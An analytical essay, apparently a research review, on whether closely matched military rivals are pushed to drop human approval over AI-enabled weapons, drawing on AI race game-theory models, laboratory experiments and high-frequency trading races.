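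On its face, this story weakens the case for human judgment. Ramos concedes that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions between the reports, and objects only to letting it make the decision, writing that "AI computes; it does not judge." A radar track in open sky is fairly easy to interpret, but a soldier in a ruined street has to infer whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

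The contrast between fighting in the sky and in the street is convincing, and it explains why air defence became automatic long before infantry combat did. His claim that AI "structurally cannot" do what a person does in close combat is much harder to accept. He is arguing against people such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who expect more data and computing power to close the gap. Given how fast AI has improved, Schmidt seems more likely to be right about many recognition tasks. But better recognition would not determine who is responsible for a mistake, whereas Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

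Removing people can also weaken command. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that a legal adviser in British targeting considers whether the military could lawfully strike, while a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still split an alliance or anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement. If AI produces targets faster than advisers can weigh such effects, an army may win more engagements but damage its own war aims.

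The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis would have fired automatically at any Soviet ship that crossed the line. In theory, this might have deterred Moscow by leaving the choice of war to Soviet captains. But Washington would have struggled to prove that software really controlled the guns. If Moscow had suspected a bluff and sent its ships on, the American captains could not have held fire.

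The war with Iran also suggests that speed is not enough. Steckler says that faster strikes did not bring strategic success, and Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, says that air power failed there even with AI's help. Neither claim shows that slower targeting would have worked better, and Iran was not an equal opponent.

Defence against a mass attack is the hardest case for people who want to keep human approval. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* argues that requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths than supervised autonomy. Suppose 60 drones arrive within two minutes and an officer needs six seconds to approve each shot. The officer can approve only 20 shots, so 40 drones get through even if no interceptor misses. An automatic system with 60 interceptors, one in ten of which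 misses, would let six through.

Deception narrows that advantage. If the enemy adds 60 decoys that the software cannot recognise, about half the interceptors go to waste and 33 drones get through. An officer who recognised every decoy instantly would still let 40 through. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a commander might accept a system that is easy to fool. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work in open sky and at sea, so he need not disagree. The dispute is about tasks between missile defence and street fighting, such as hunting vehicles behind the front, where both speed and correct identification matter.

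### Rules and design may reduce the pressure

Keeping approval can become the better choice even for a commander who distrusts her rival. In the earlier scoring example, it was better only if *p*, the chance that the rival would drop approval, was below one in three.

An agreement can lower *p*, the chance that the other side drops approval. A law can impose a penalty, *c*, for dropping it. Better design can make a late response less disastrous, which raises *x*, the score of a side that keeps approval when the other drops it, above 0. With the other scores unchanged, keeping approval is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *xp*, and dropping it is worth 3 − *p* − *c*. Keeping it is better when *p* is below (1 + *c*)/(3 − *x*).

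| Change | *c* | *x* | Keep approval if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 in 3 |
| Design softens the loss | 0 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Law penalises dropping approval | 1 | 0 | 2 in 3 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Certainty |

Modest changes can have a large combined effect, but parity works against them by putting a side at a greater disadvantage if it alone keeps requiring human approval.

Before allied governments fully integrate AI into targeting, Summers wants them to agree now on which judgments humans must keep making. Summers accepts that they cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and wants them to redesign it, partly by using AI to improve it. An agreement among NATO members could stop them from lowering one another's standards, but it would not make Russia less likely to drop human approval. Volpi Hiebert proposes that middle powers write a code of conduct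 and preserve it until the great powers see its value.

ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Drawing partly on a study of drivers in automated cars, the group argues that people can barely understand a situation in less than three seconds and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and the rule would exempt time-critical defensive systems.

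The exemption covers the situation where speed matters most. ARI also says that an operator cannot properly assess and override the machine when a whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which makes five seconds look short. It answers that time is only a first condition, and that operators also need training and clear displays. A more persuasive benefit of the rule is that officers would have to justify autonomy rather than human control. Someone who thinks evenly matched opponents push each other toward autonomy would reply that commanders in such a war would sign waivers every day.

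Militaries can be designed so that speed matters less. Some stock exchanges have changed their trading rules so that a tiny lead in speed earns less. Enemies have no shared exchange to set such rules, but a military can spread out its launchers, build shelters and keep spare aircraft so that it loses less if it responds a few seconds late. Because it can do this without trusting its rival or inspecting the rival's software, design is the most promising of these remedies between close rivals. It would help less against a missile aimed at a city.

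Horowitz and Kahn warn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that diplomatic talks may become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". United Nations negotiations have moved slowly since the 2010s, while armies have begun to deploy AI. They fear that diplomats will misunderstand the technology they write rules for, while armies follow a patchwork of policies without learning from one another. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the document from the latest REAIM summit on responsible military AI.

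This is a serious objection to treaties negotiated far from military practice, especially coming from people who want international cooperation. It is a weaker objection to a national law or to better design. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue the talks, with more attention to helping armies use AI safely.

The objection looked stronger by November 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* that both countries looked set to resist negotiations on binding rules at a meeting in Geneva. Analysts quoted before the conference in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) doubted that it could keep pace with the weapons. But this is weak evidence about parity, because the US and Russia are not equals in AI. Bondar finds that Russia adapts Western and Chinese models rather than trying to compete at the frontier.

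### Where the views part

People on all sides agree that armies are using more AI. They disagree about five things:

- **Whether closeness raises risk-taking.** If parity is decisive, equals should take more risk than unequal rivals with as much to lose. If jamming, shortages and enmity are the main causes, narrowing the gap should make little difference once those are held constant. A third possibility is that the laggard takes the most risk.
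- **Whether speed beats judgment.** Automatic fire has a clear advantage against a mass drone attack, and human judgment matters more in a crowded street. The disagreement is over how many military tasks resemble the drone attack, and how quickly better software will add to them.
- **What caused past grants of autonomy.** McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. Those incentives include both rivalry and jamming. It would help to know whether armies dropped approval when the enemy's AI caught up, when jamming grew worse or when they ran short of pilots.
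- **Whether rules bend.** Steckler expects a major war to loosen reviews, while ARI thinks a law could make each exception deliberate. The test is how often commanders ask for exceptions under pressure, and how often anyone refuses.
- **Whether nominal review is real.** The Israeli military and some of its own officers disagree about this. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports similar fears from a hearing in Washington. Counting the machine's mistakes that reviewers actually catch would tell us more than counting approvals.

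## Whether close rivals take more risk, in models and experiments

In a formal model, a researcher can change the gap between two rivals and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do in a war. Most of these models describe races to build a dangerous new technology, so they apply only by analogy to a commander's decision about whether to let AI fire on its own. But they show when evenly matched rivals should take more risk than unequal ones, and when they should take less.

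### Why a small lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *x*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *η*, where *η* is enmity. When *η* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

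Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the laggard gets (1 − *η*)*s*. The laggard could cut its own safety in order to win, but a win is worth only the chance that its AI works, which is its safety level, so it has no reason to go below (1 − *η*)*s*. To stay in front of a laggard that goes that low, the leader must keep the difference in safety, *s* − (1 − *η*)*s* = *ηs*, no larger than Δ. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/*η*, or complete safety if the gap is at least *η*.

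Adding teams makes this race more dangerous only because it brings the top two closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, two teams are 0.67 apart on average, and the chance of disaster is 42 per cent. With five teams, the top two are 0.33 apart on average, and the chance of disaster is 67 per cent. The other three teams don't otherwise affect the leader's choice.

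In that race the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states compete for a powerful military technology, and each has a performance of *k* = *x* − *s*. The chance that state 1 wins is

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* is decisiveness. If *m* is 2, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning. If *m* is 10, the same lead gives 73 per cent, and if *m* is 50 it gives more than 99 per cent. State 1's expected payoff is

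*s*₁ × P(1 wins) + (1 − *η*) × *s*₂ × P(2 wins)

which values the outcomes just as Armstrong and colleagues did.

For very large *m*, the leader's safety is still min(1, Δ/*η*), and the laggard's is (1 − *η*) times that. With *η* at 0.9, a gap Δ of 0.45 gives the leader a safety of 0.5 and the laggard 0.05. A gap of 0.09 lowers these to 0.1 and 0.01. With no gap, neither side takes any precautions, so whoever wins causes a disaster.

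Two sensible governments can end up with zero safety even though neither wants a disaster, because each small cut adds very little risk by itself. If both chose a safety level of 0.3, either could drop to 0.29 and win for certain instead of half the time. Its rival could then drop to 0.28, and so on down to zero.

### Luck makes equals safer

That downward spiral depends on a tiny cut in safety being enough to win. When luck matters more in the contest, the same cut raises the chance of winning by less. At exact parity, a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by *m*/4 times the size of the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth *ηs*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where the state would have won anyway. These effects balance when (*m*/4) × *ηs* = 1/2, so each side chooses a safety level of 2/(*mη*) or 1, whichever is smaller.

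With *η* at 0.9, equals choose a safety of 0.22 when *m* is 10 and 0.44 when *m* is 5. Below about 2.2, they choose complete safety. Solving the same equations for unequal states gives the following chances of disaster:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | No gap | Gap of 0.09 | Gap of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| 5 | 56% | 55% | 44% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 5% |

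Most of the table supports the common worry that close rivals take more risk. When *m* is 5 or 10, the rivals need only be roughly level, because a gap of 0.09 is almost as dangerous as no gap.

The pattern reverses in the bottom row, where evenly matched rivals take every precaution but a competitor 0.45 behind lowers its safety to about 0.87. Dropping precautions improves its chance of winning, and because it will probably still lose, it seldom has to bear the consequences. Parity is therefore safer when luck plays a large part in the result.

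Enmity matters at least as much as the gap between rivals. Halving *η* doubles the level of safety that evenly matched rivals choose, until it reaches 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of a next-generation fighter jet, on which even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners because coming second would leave them only slightly worse off.

They also think decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. Once the estimates became more certain, the United States spent heavily on the bomb and went ahead with the first test, despite physicist Edward Teller's earlier fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by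 then, so higher enmity could explain the change just as well.

By this reasoning, the pressure on a commander should be strongest in well-understood contests, such as missile defence, where a fraction of a second reliably decides who wins.

### Rivals have to know that they are close

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know every team's capability with teams that know only their own. For example, two teams might each have a capability of 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 2, with enmity at 1. If each knows only its own capability, it expects to be well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.9. If they learn that they are equal, both choose a safety level of zero.

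Information can also make a race safer. If one of these teams had a capability of only 0.8, the other would move from 0.9 to complete safety once it learned how large its lead was. Averaged over all possible pairs, though, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they know both. It is zero when they know neither, because a team that doesn't know how capable it is expects to gain too little from reducing safety.

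When luck also affects who wins, hiding capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with *η* at 0.9, secrecy is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6, because the main danger is then that two states discover they are level. Openness is safer below 6, where the main danger is that a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and stays in a race it would otherwise have given up.

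The Cold War missile race illustrates that second danger. In 1957 the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time it learned of the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the space race, in which the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed publicly how close the two programmes were and pushed the United States to speed up. They give one historical case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, which illustrates their argument but doesn't test it. The missile case suggests that a country that believes it is behind can be as strongly motivated as one that believes it is level.

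Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to hold back together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms whose newest systems stay hidden from rivals until they are deployed. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds, which makes breaking an agreement to go slowly more attractive. Militaries have the same problem with permission settings, since an enemy may not discover that a system can fire without approval until it does so.

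Beliefs about safety matter as well as beliefs about capability. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a side that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's sees extra value in going first. This extra value equals *D* × (*π*self − *π*rival), where *D* is the loss from a disaster and each *π* is the believed chance that a side's AI turns out safe. If a government puts its own chance at 95 per cent and its rival's at 85, the extra value is a tenth of the loss from a disaster. Both governments can believe their own AI is safer, and two that are equally capable may be especially prone to this, since neither can assume that the other will probably lose.

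### When the side that is behind is more dangerous

In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In their model, two states move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the third level can deploy without risk.

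In one example, a state that deploys its most capable version runs an 11 per cent risk of a disaster that harms both sides. Deploying a version one step below its limit reduces the risk to 1 per cent. A laggard at the first level has only one version, so it must accept the 11 per cent risk if it deploys. If it reaches the second level, it can deploy the same capability at a 1 per cent risk.

Whether the laggard gambles depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that its basic version settles the contest in one attempt. Under the conditions Stafford and colleagues set out, there are three ranges:

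- If the product is high, the laggard deploys at once, and the overall risk falls if it catches up.
- If the product is in the middle, the laggard waits, and the risk rises when it catches up because both sides then deploy.
- If the product is very low (0.02 or less in this example), nobody deploys until the technology is safe.

So a competitor that has fallen behind is dangerous when it hates to lose and has crude technology that might still work. It is harmless if it has no chance of catching up or is friendly toward its rival. Russia would fit the dangerous case if it fielded the V2U drone, discussed earlier, without an operator because Ukraine's software was better.

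#### Why the models disagree

Both papers assume a trade-off between safety and winning, so that assumption can't explain the difference between their results. Timing is one thing that can. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose only once, so evenly matched states have no reason to wait, and a small cut in safety may decide which of them wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can wait, and a state with an equal rival has a fair chance of being the first to reach a version of the technology that is both safe and effective.

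The models also differ in what the loser can do. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic version, only the winner uses its technology, so a desperate laggard does harm only if it wins. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard can deploy immediately and cause the disaster itself. War is more like this second model, because both armies use their weapons, and the loser's weapons can kill civilians or start an escalation as easily as the winner's.

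Another difference is which outcome is reported. Stafford and colleagues' model can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of choices that neither side would change alone, and they report the one with the lowest risk. The evenly matched rivals in their results may therefore be careful because they have managed to coordinate on caution. Two armies that distrust each other could easily end up in a riskier equilibrium.

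But the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is behind can still win, much as in a contest with low decisiveness. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, low decisiveness also makes the laggard take more risk than two equal rivals would. Both models suggest that parity is most dangerous when a small lead decides the winner, while a gap is most dangerous if the weaker side can still win by gambling.

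A newer model can produce both patterns. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it at a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly even, both race unless they think losing control of the AI would be extremely harmful. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Two of the paper's seven contributors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though the result about gaps doesn't obviously help that cause.

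In another recent model, how close the rivals are makes no difference to whether a mutual pause can hold. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, models what a country gains by building superintelligence while its rival pauses. The country gains *W* if it keeps control of the AI and loses *D* if it doesn't, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 per cent. The chance of winning a race between the two countries doesn't affect the threshold, because a country that has paused isn't racing.

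This explains why closeness matters in some models and not in others. In Roussel and colleagues' version, pausing handicaps a state but does not take it out of the race, so a strong leader can pause and still win. Likewise, an army that keeps human approval can still fight, only more slowly, so the size of its lead should affect how much it minds the delay.

### The number of rivals is a separate question

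Several recent papers on competition between AI companies vary something other than how closely matched the companies are. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) vary the number of firms. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks). Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in a UChicago Harris (2026) article that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

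These results are about the number of firms and the resources each one has. They are evidence that competition can make sensible firms do something they would rather not do, but not that two close firms are more reckless than two unequal ones. Extra firms are dangerous here because each one devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model extra teams were dangerous because they narrowed the gap between the leading teams.

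Even the effect of the number of competitors depends on the model. In an earlier paper, Polborn (2025) found that the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, and that adding more reduces recklessness. In that model, all players choose the same level of activity even if they value winning differently, and only the most reckless player determines whether a given level can last. If real armies behave like this, we could learn little about whether two rivals are equally strong or equally keen to win from the fact that they allow their machines the same freedom.

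Similarity is also different from parity. Two air-defence systems could be equally good but work in different ways, or could share the same software while one has much better radars. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. They also describe an opposite distortion, in which firms hold back to learn from a rival's experiments. An army might likewise let its enemy be the first to discover what goes wrong with autonomous weapons.

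#### Whether a bargain depends on the gap

Hill and Gerras suggested that parity might eventually make it easier to agree on rules for human control. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examined a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up trying to build the most powerful technology. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. Stafford and Trager had in mind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power.

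This bargain depends heavily on the size of the gap. In one example with high stakes, each side has a stock of discoveries, and the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer fears being caught. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. When the everyday benefits of AI research are small, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race because a laggard far enough behind gives up.

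When rivals are close and the stakes are high, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to accept an agreement that leaves it in second place. This is a reason to doubt that parity makes every kind of agreement easier. It does not rule out a symmetrical agreement in which both sides keep human approval, because neither would have to accept second place.

### Is dropping approval like lowering safety?

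These models apply to dropping an officer's approval only if doing so, like lowering *s*, makes a side more likely both to win and to cause a disaster. The Patriot's automatic mode met both conditions. Many other cases fit less well.

Human approval sometimes improves performance, as Ukrainian drone units and gun-turret crews found. We could write performance as *x* + (*b* − *c*)*s*, where *s* is now the share of shots that a person approves, *b* is the performance gained by catching errors and *c* is the performance lost to delay. The models assume that *c* is larger than *b*. If *b* is larger, approval makes a side safer and more likely to win, so both sides will keep it however evenly matched they are.

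As the software improves, *b* will shrink, so better AI could create the trade-off that the models assume where it does not exist today. Stafford and colleagues describe a related danger called risk compensation. In one of their low-enmity examples, both states hold back their most capable version when the risk of disaster is above about 20 per cent, but deploy it at every stage of the race when the risk is below about 17 per cent. Reducing the risk from 21 per cent to 16 can therefore make a disaster more likely overall. They apply this to autonomous weapons, and worry that partial improvements will persuade governments to remove people while substantial risks remain.

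In most of these models a disaster ends the contest, but military contests repeat, and an air-defence crew that makes a terrible mistake may have to fight again the next day under different orders. Commanders can learn from errors and require approval again, as they did with the Patriot. They can also punish a rival that drops approval by dropping it themselves, and the fear of this might keep both sides careful. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) modelled the United States and China racing towards AGI and found that repeated play made the competitive incentives worse, while the prospect of catastrophic shared risks created conditions for cooperation.

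Real accidents may also harm different people than the models assume. In Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, a disaster hurts everyone equally, whereas a Patriot missile that hits a friendly jet mainly hurts its own side. This should make commanders more careful than the models predict, because they can't shift the harm onto others. Stafford and colleagues tried a version in which each side's risks fall only on itself, and their main results held. Competition can still push both sides to take risks that neither would take alone.

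In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, both states chose less safety when the loser's tests contributed to the danger as well as the winner's, because each state received less of the benefit from its own precautions. Two armies whose automated systems could jointly start an escalation might reason similarly. If the enemy's system is likely to cause the accident anyway, one side gains less protection from requiring an officer's approval.

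### What people do in experiments

The models assume that both sides calculate correctly. Several experiments bear on whether real people respond to rivalry as the models predict, but few vary how closely matched the rivals are.

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate*, Horowitz (2016) used two survey experiments to test when Americans support autonomous weapons. Support for developing them rose significantly when people had reason to fear that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Americans also became much more willing to use them when that would protect US troops. The first result is good evidence that a rival's program makes autonomy more acceptable to the public. It doesn't show whether an equal rival matters more than a weak one, because the experiment varied whether rivals were developing the weapons, not how capable those rivals were.

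*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame that is closer to a commander's decision. Players in an imagined future crisis controlled forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. They used different settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. The players' signaling suggests that a side may grant autonomy to send the enemy a message rather than to react faster, a motive that the race models leave out. But the game was exploratory and had no comparison group, so it does not test whether competition, or how closely matched the rivals are, affects how much autonomy they grant.

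#### A race between safe and unsafe development

The newest experiment most closely resembles the race models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of ending it.

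Each Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback, which applied only if the player won or tied. The experimenters set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups and kept the rules of the competition the same. They had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results did not support either prediction. The 60 and 90 per cent groups did not differ significantly, and many people chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

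The rival's last move mattered more. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the other player did. This finding held across the different versions of the analysis and supports the idea that each side reacts to the other's recklessness.

The effect in the title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, a lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

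The experimenters also did not assign the gaps between players. A player was behind because of earlier choices, often because of choosing Safe when the other player did not, so cautious people may have been more likely to end up behind. The analysis also assumes that risk-taking only rises or only falls as a player's position goes from far behind to far ahead. It would therefore have trouble detecting a peak in the middle, which we would expect if parity is especially dangerous. The experiment provides modest evidence that frustrated laggards take more risk, and almost none about the effect of parity.

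To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When the risk is low, players who always choose Unsafe do best. At medium risk, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then respond to the other player. At the highest risk, it is to start with Safe and then respond. The version that best fits the data contains a lot of random behaviour, so real players followed these strategies only loosely.

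Older experiments on contests also give some support to the view that laggards take more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise a literature in which people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win, and when more of the reward goes to the winner. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the view that people gamble most when the contest is even. The second fits the models' emphasis on enmity.

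#### Level and unequal players

The experiment that comes closest to separating the effect of competition from the effect of closeness is about innovation, not weapons or AI. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz studied pairs of laboratory participants who acted as firms. Each firm could pay for research that might move its technology up a step. The experimenters varied competition by changing how much profit the two firms made when their technology was at the same level. Under fierce competition, they made very little.

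Fiercer competition made level firms invest significantly more in research, because they could escape a bad position by moving ahead. It also reduced the reward for catching up, so laggards invested less, particularly when the game was short. Because these effects were opposite, a study that averaged over all the firms could have missed both.

This is the best experimental support for the idea that closeness has an effect beyond that of competition itself. But the participants were buying research, which corresponds to resources in the terms used here, not to permission or risk. A firm that invests more isn't necessarily skipping safety checks. The laggards' behaviour also seems to conflict with Fernández Domingos and Han's results, perhaps because catching up cost money in this experiment, whereas in theirs the faster choice paid more immediately and carried a risk only for players who went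 on to win or tie. An army that is behind may face either situation. If it has to buy better drones to catch up, it may give up, but it would spend very little to let the drones it already has fire without approval.

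## What the speed race in financial trading did to human control

Financial markets are a real race that can be compared with the models and laboratory games. Trading firms compete at the same task thousands of times a day, and exchange records show who won and by how much. In the early 2000s, traders on exchange floors and at desks still handled most transactions, but computers now handle almost all of them in the main markets.

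The most competitive of these firms are high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second. They compete on latency, the delay between an event and a system's response to it.

### How firms race for a stale price

Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trades in New York at about $100 a share. A market maker, a firm that posts prices at which it will buy and sell, is offering 1,000 shares at $100.01. Then the price of a futures contract on the same index jumps in Chicago, and every trading firm can work out that the fund is now worth $100.05. The market maker's offer is now stale, four cents too cheap. Its computer sends a message to cancel the offer, while computers at three other firms send orders to buy.

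The New York exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the cancellation arrives first, the buyers get nothing. If a buyer's order arrives first, that firm gains about $40 at the market maker's expense, and the exchange tells the others they were too late. Traders call this latency arbitrage.

The prize remains even when all four firms are equally fast. Each has a one in four chance of arriving first, so the market maker loses $40 three times out of four. It has to recover that average loss of $30 by offering ordinary investors slightly worse prices.

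*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) attributes the race to the design of exchanges. As long as an exchange processes orders one by one, somebody is always first, however fast everyone becomes. The paper tested this on the trade between Chicago futures and a New York fund. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) reports that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but stayed just as profitable. Firms had to keep getting faster to make the same profit. In 2010, a company laid a $300 million cable that cut the time data took to travel between the two cities from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, firms were using microwave towers to send it even faster.

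A person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to press a button when a light comes on, so even in 2005 nobody could have caught the typical opportunity by hand. Over the next six years the opportunities became about 14 times shorter, but this took no further decisions away from people, because firms had already allowed their software to make these trades. The firms were now competing on speed and on the money they spent to get it.

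### Close races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data show who won a race but not who lost, because they leave out failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, including attempts to buy or cancel that came too late. The record covered the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages.

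Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average share's trading day but accounted for about 22 per cent of its trading volume. A typical race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. Their estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how they define a race.

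Six firms accounted for 82 per cent of race wins and 87 per cent of losses. They seem to have been very evenly matched. The most successful firm won 21 per cent of races and lost 18 per cent, while the second won 18 per cent and lost 27 per cent. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

The way Aquilina and colleagues counted races guarantees close finishes. They counted a second message only if it arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first, and never more than 500 microseconds later, so a firm that was always two milliseconds behind would not appear as a loser. When they allowed gaps of up to three milliseconds, the share of volume in races doubled to 44 per cent. The London records show that closely matched firms race constantly, but not whether less evenly matched firms would race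 less.

### What happened when the gaps changed

A better test needs the speed gap between firms to change for a reason the firms did not choose. *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016) uses bad weather. Microwaves carry prices between Chicago and New York about 30 per cent faster than cable, but in 2011 and 2012 only a small group of firms had microwave links. Heavy rain or snow disrupts these links, so those firms lost their speed advantage whenever it rained hard along the route.

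Share prices in New York then reacted to news from Chicago about two milliseconds later than usual. Trading costs fell by up to 5.2 per cent, and prices became less volatile. A more lasting version of this change came in the winter of 2012–13, when one microwave provider began selling its price updates to anyone who subscribed. Both times, narrowing the speed gap between traders made the market calmer. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that competition is most harmful between equals.

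Levelling the firms' speeds protected the slower ones, but the London firms were still racing constantly in 2015, when the leaders were nearly level. Equality can reduce the damage to slower traders without removing the leaders' reasons to spend more on speed. Harts, who led a lobby group for high-frequency traders, went too far in taking the study as evidence that wide adoption of fast technology solves the problem it creates.

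When it rained, firms' systems switched automatically to the slower cable or stopped trading. The gap between rivals changed by two milliseconds, but a human trader needed a hundred times as long to react, so the change could hardly have brought people back into the decision. This is a real example of the earlier point that as machines get faster, unequal rivals have almost as much reason to drop human approval as equal ones.

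How closely matched firms are probably affects how much they spend. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency traders in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. A firm's revenue depended on its speed relative to its rivals, not its absolute speed. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections earned more, and the fastest firm did especially well. A firm just behind the leader therefore has much to gain from a tiny improvement in speed.

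A firm far behind its rivals has less to gain from a speed upgrade. In Sweden, new firms were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market. Only about half of the 16 firms studied reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and the rest may have used their computers for other strategies. These findings resemble the laboratory experiment on innovation, in which laggards invested less. But Baron and colleagues measured revenue rather than spending on speed, so the effect on investment is an inference. All the firms they studied had also already automated their trading.

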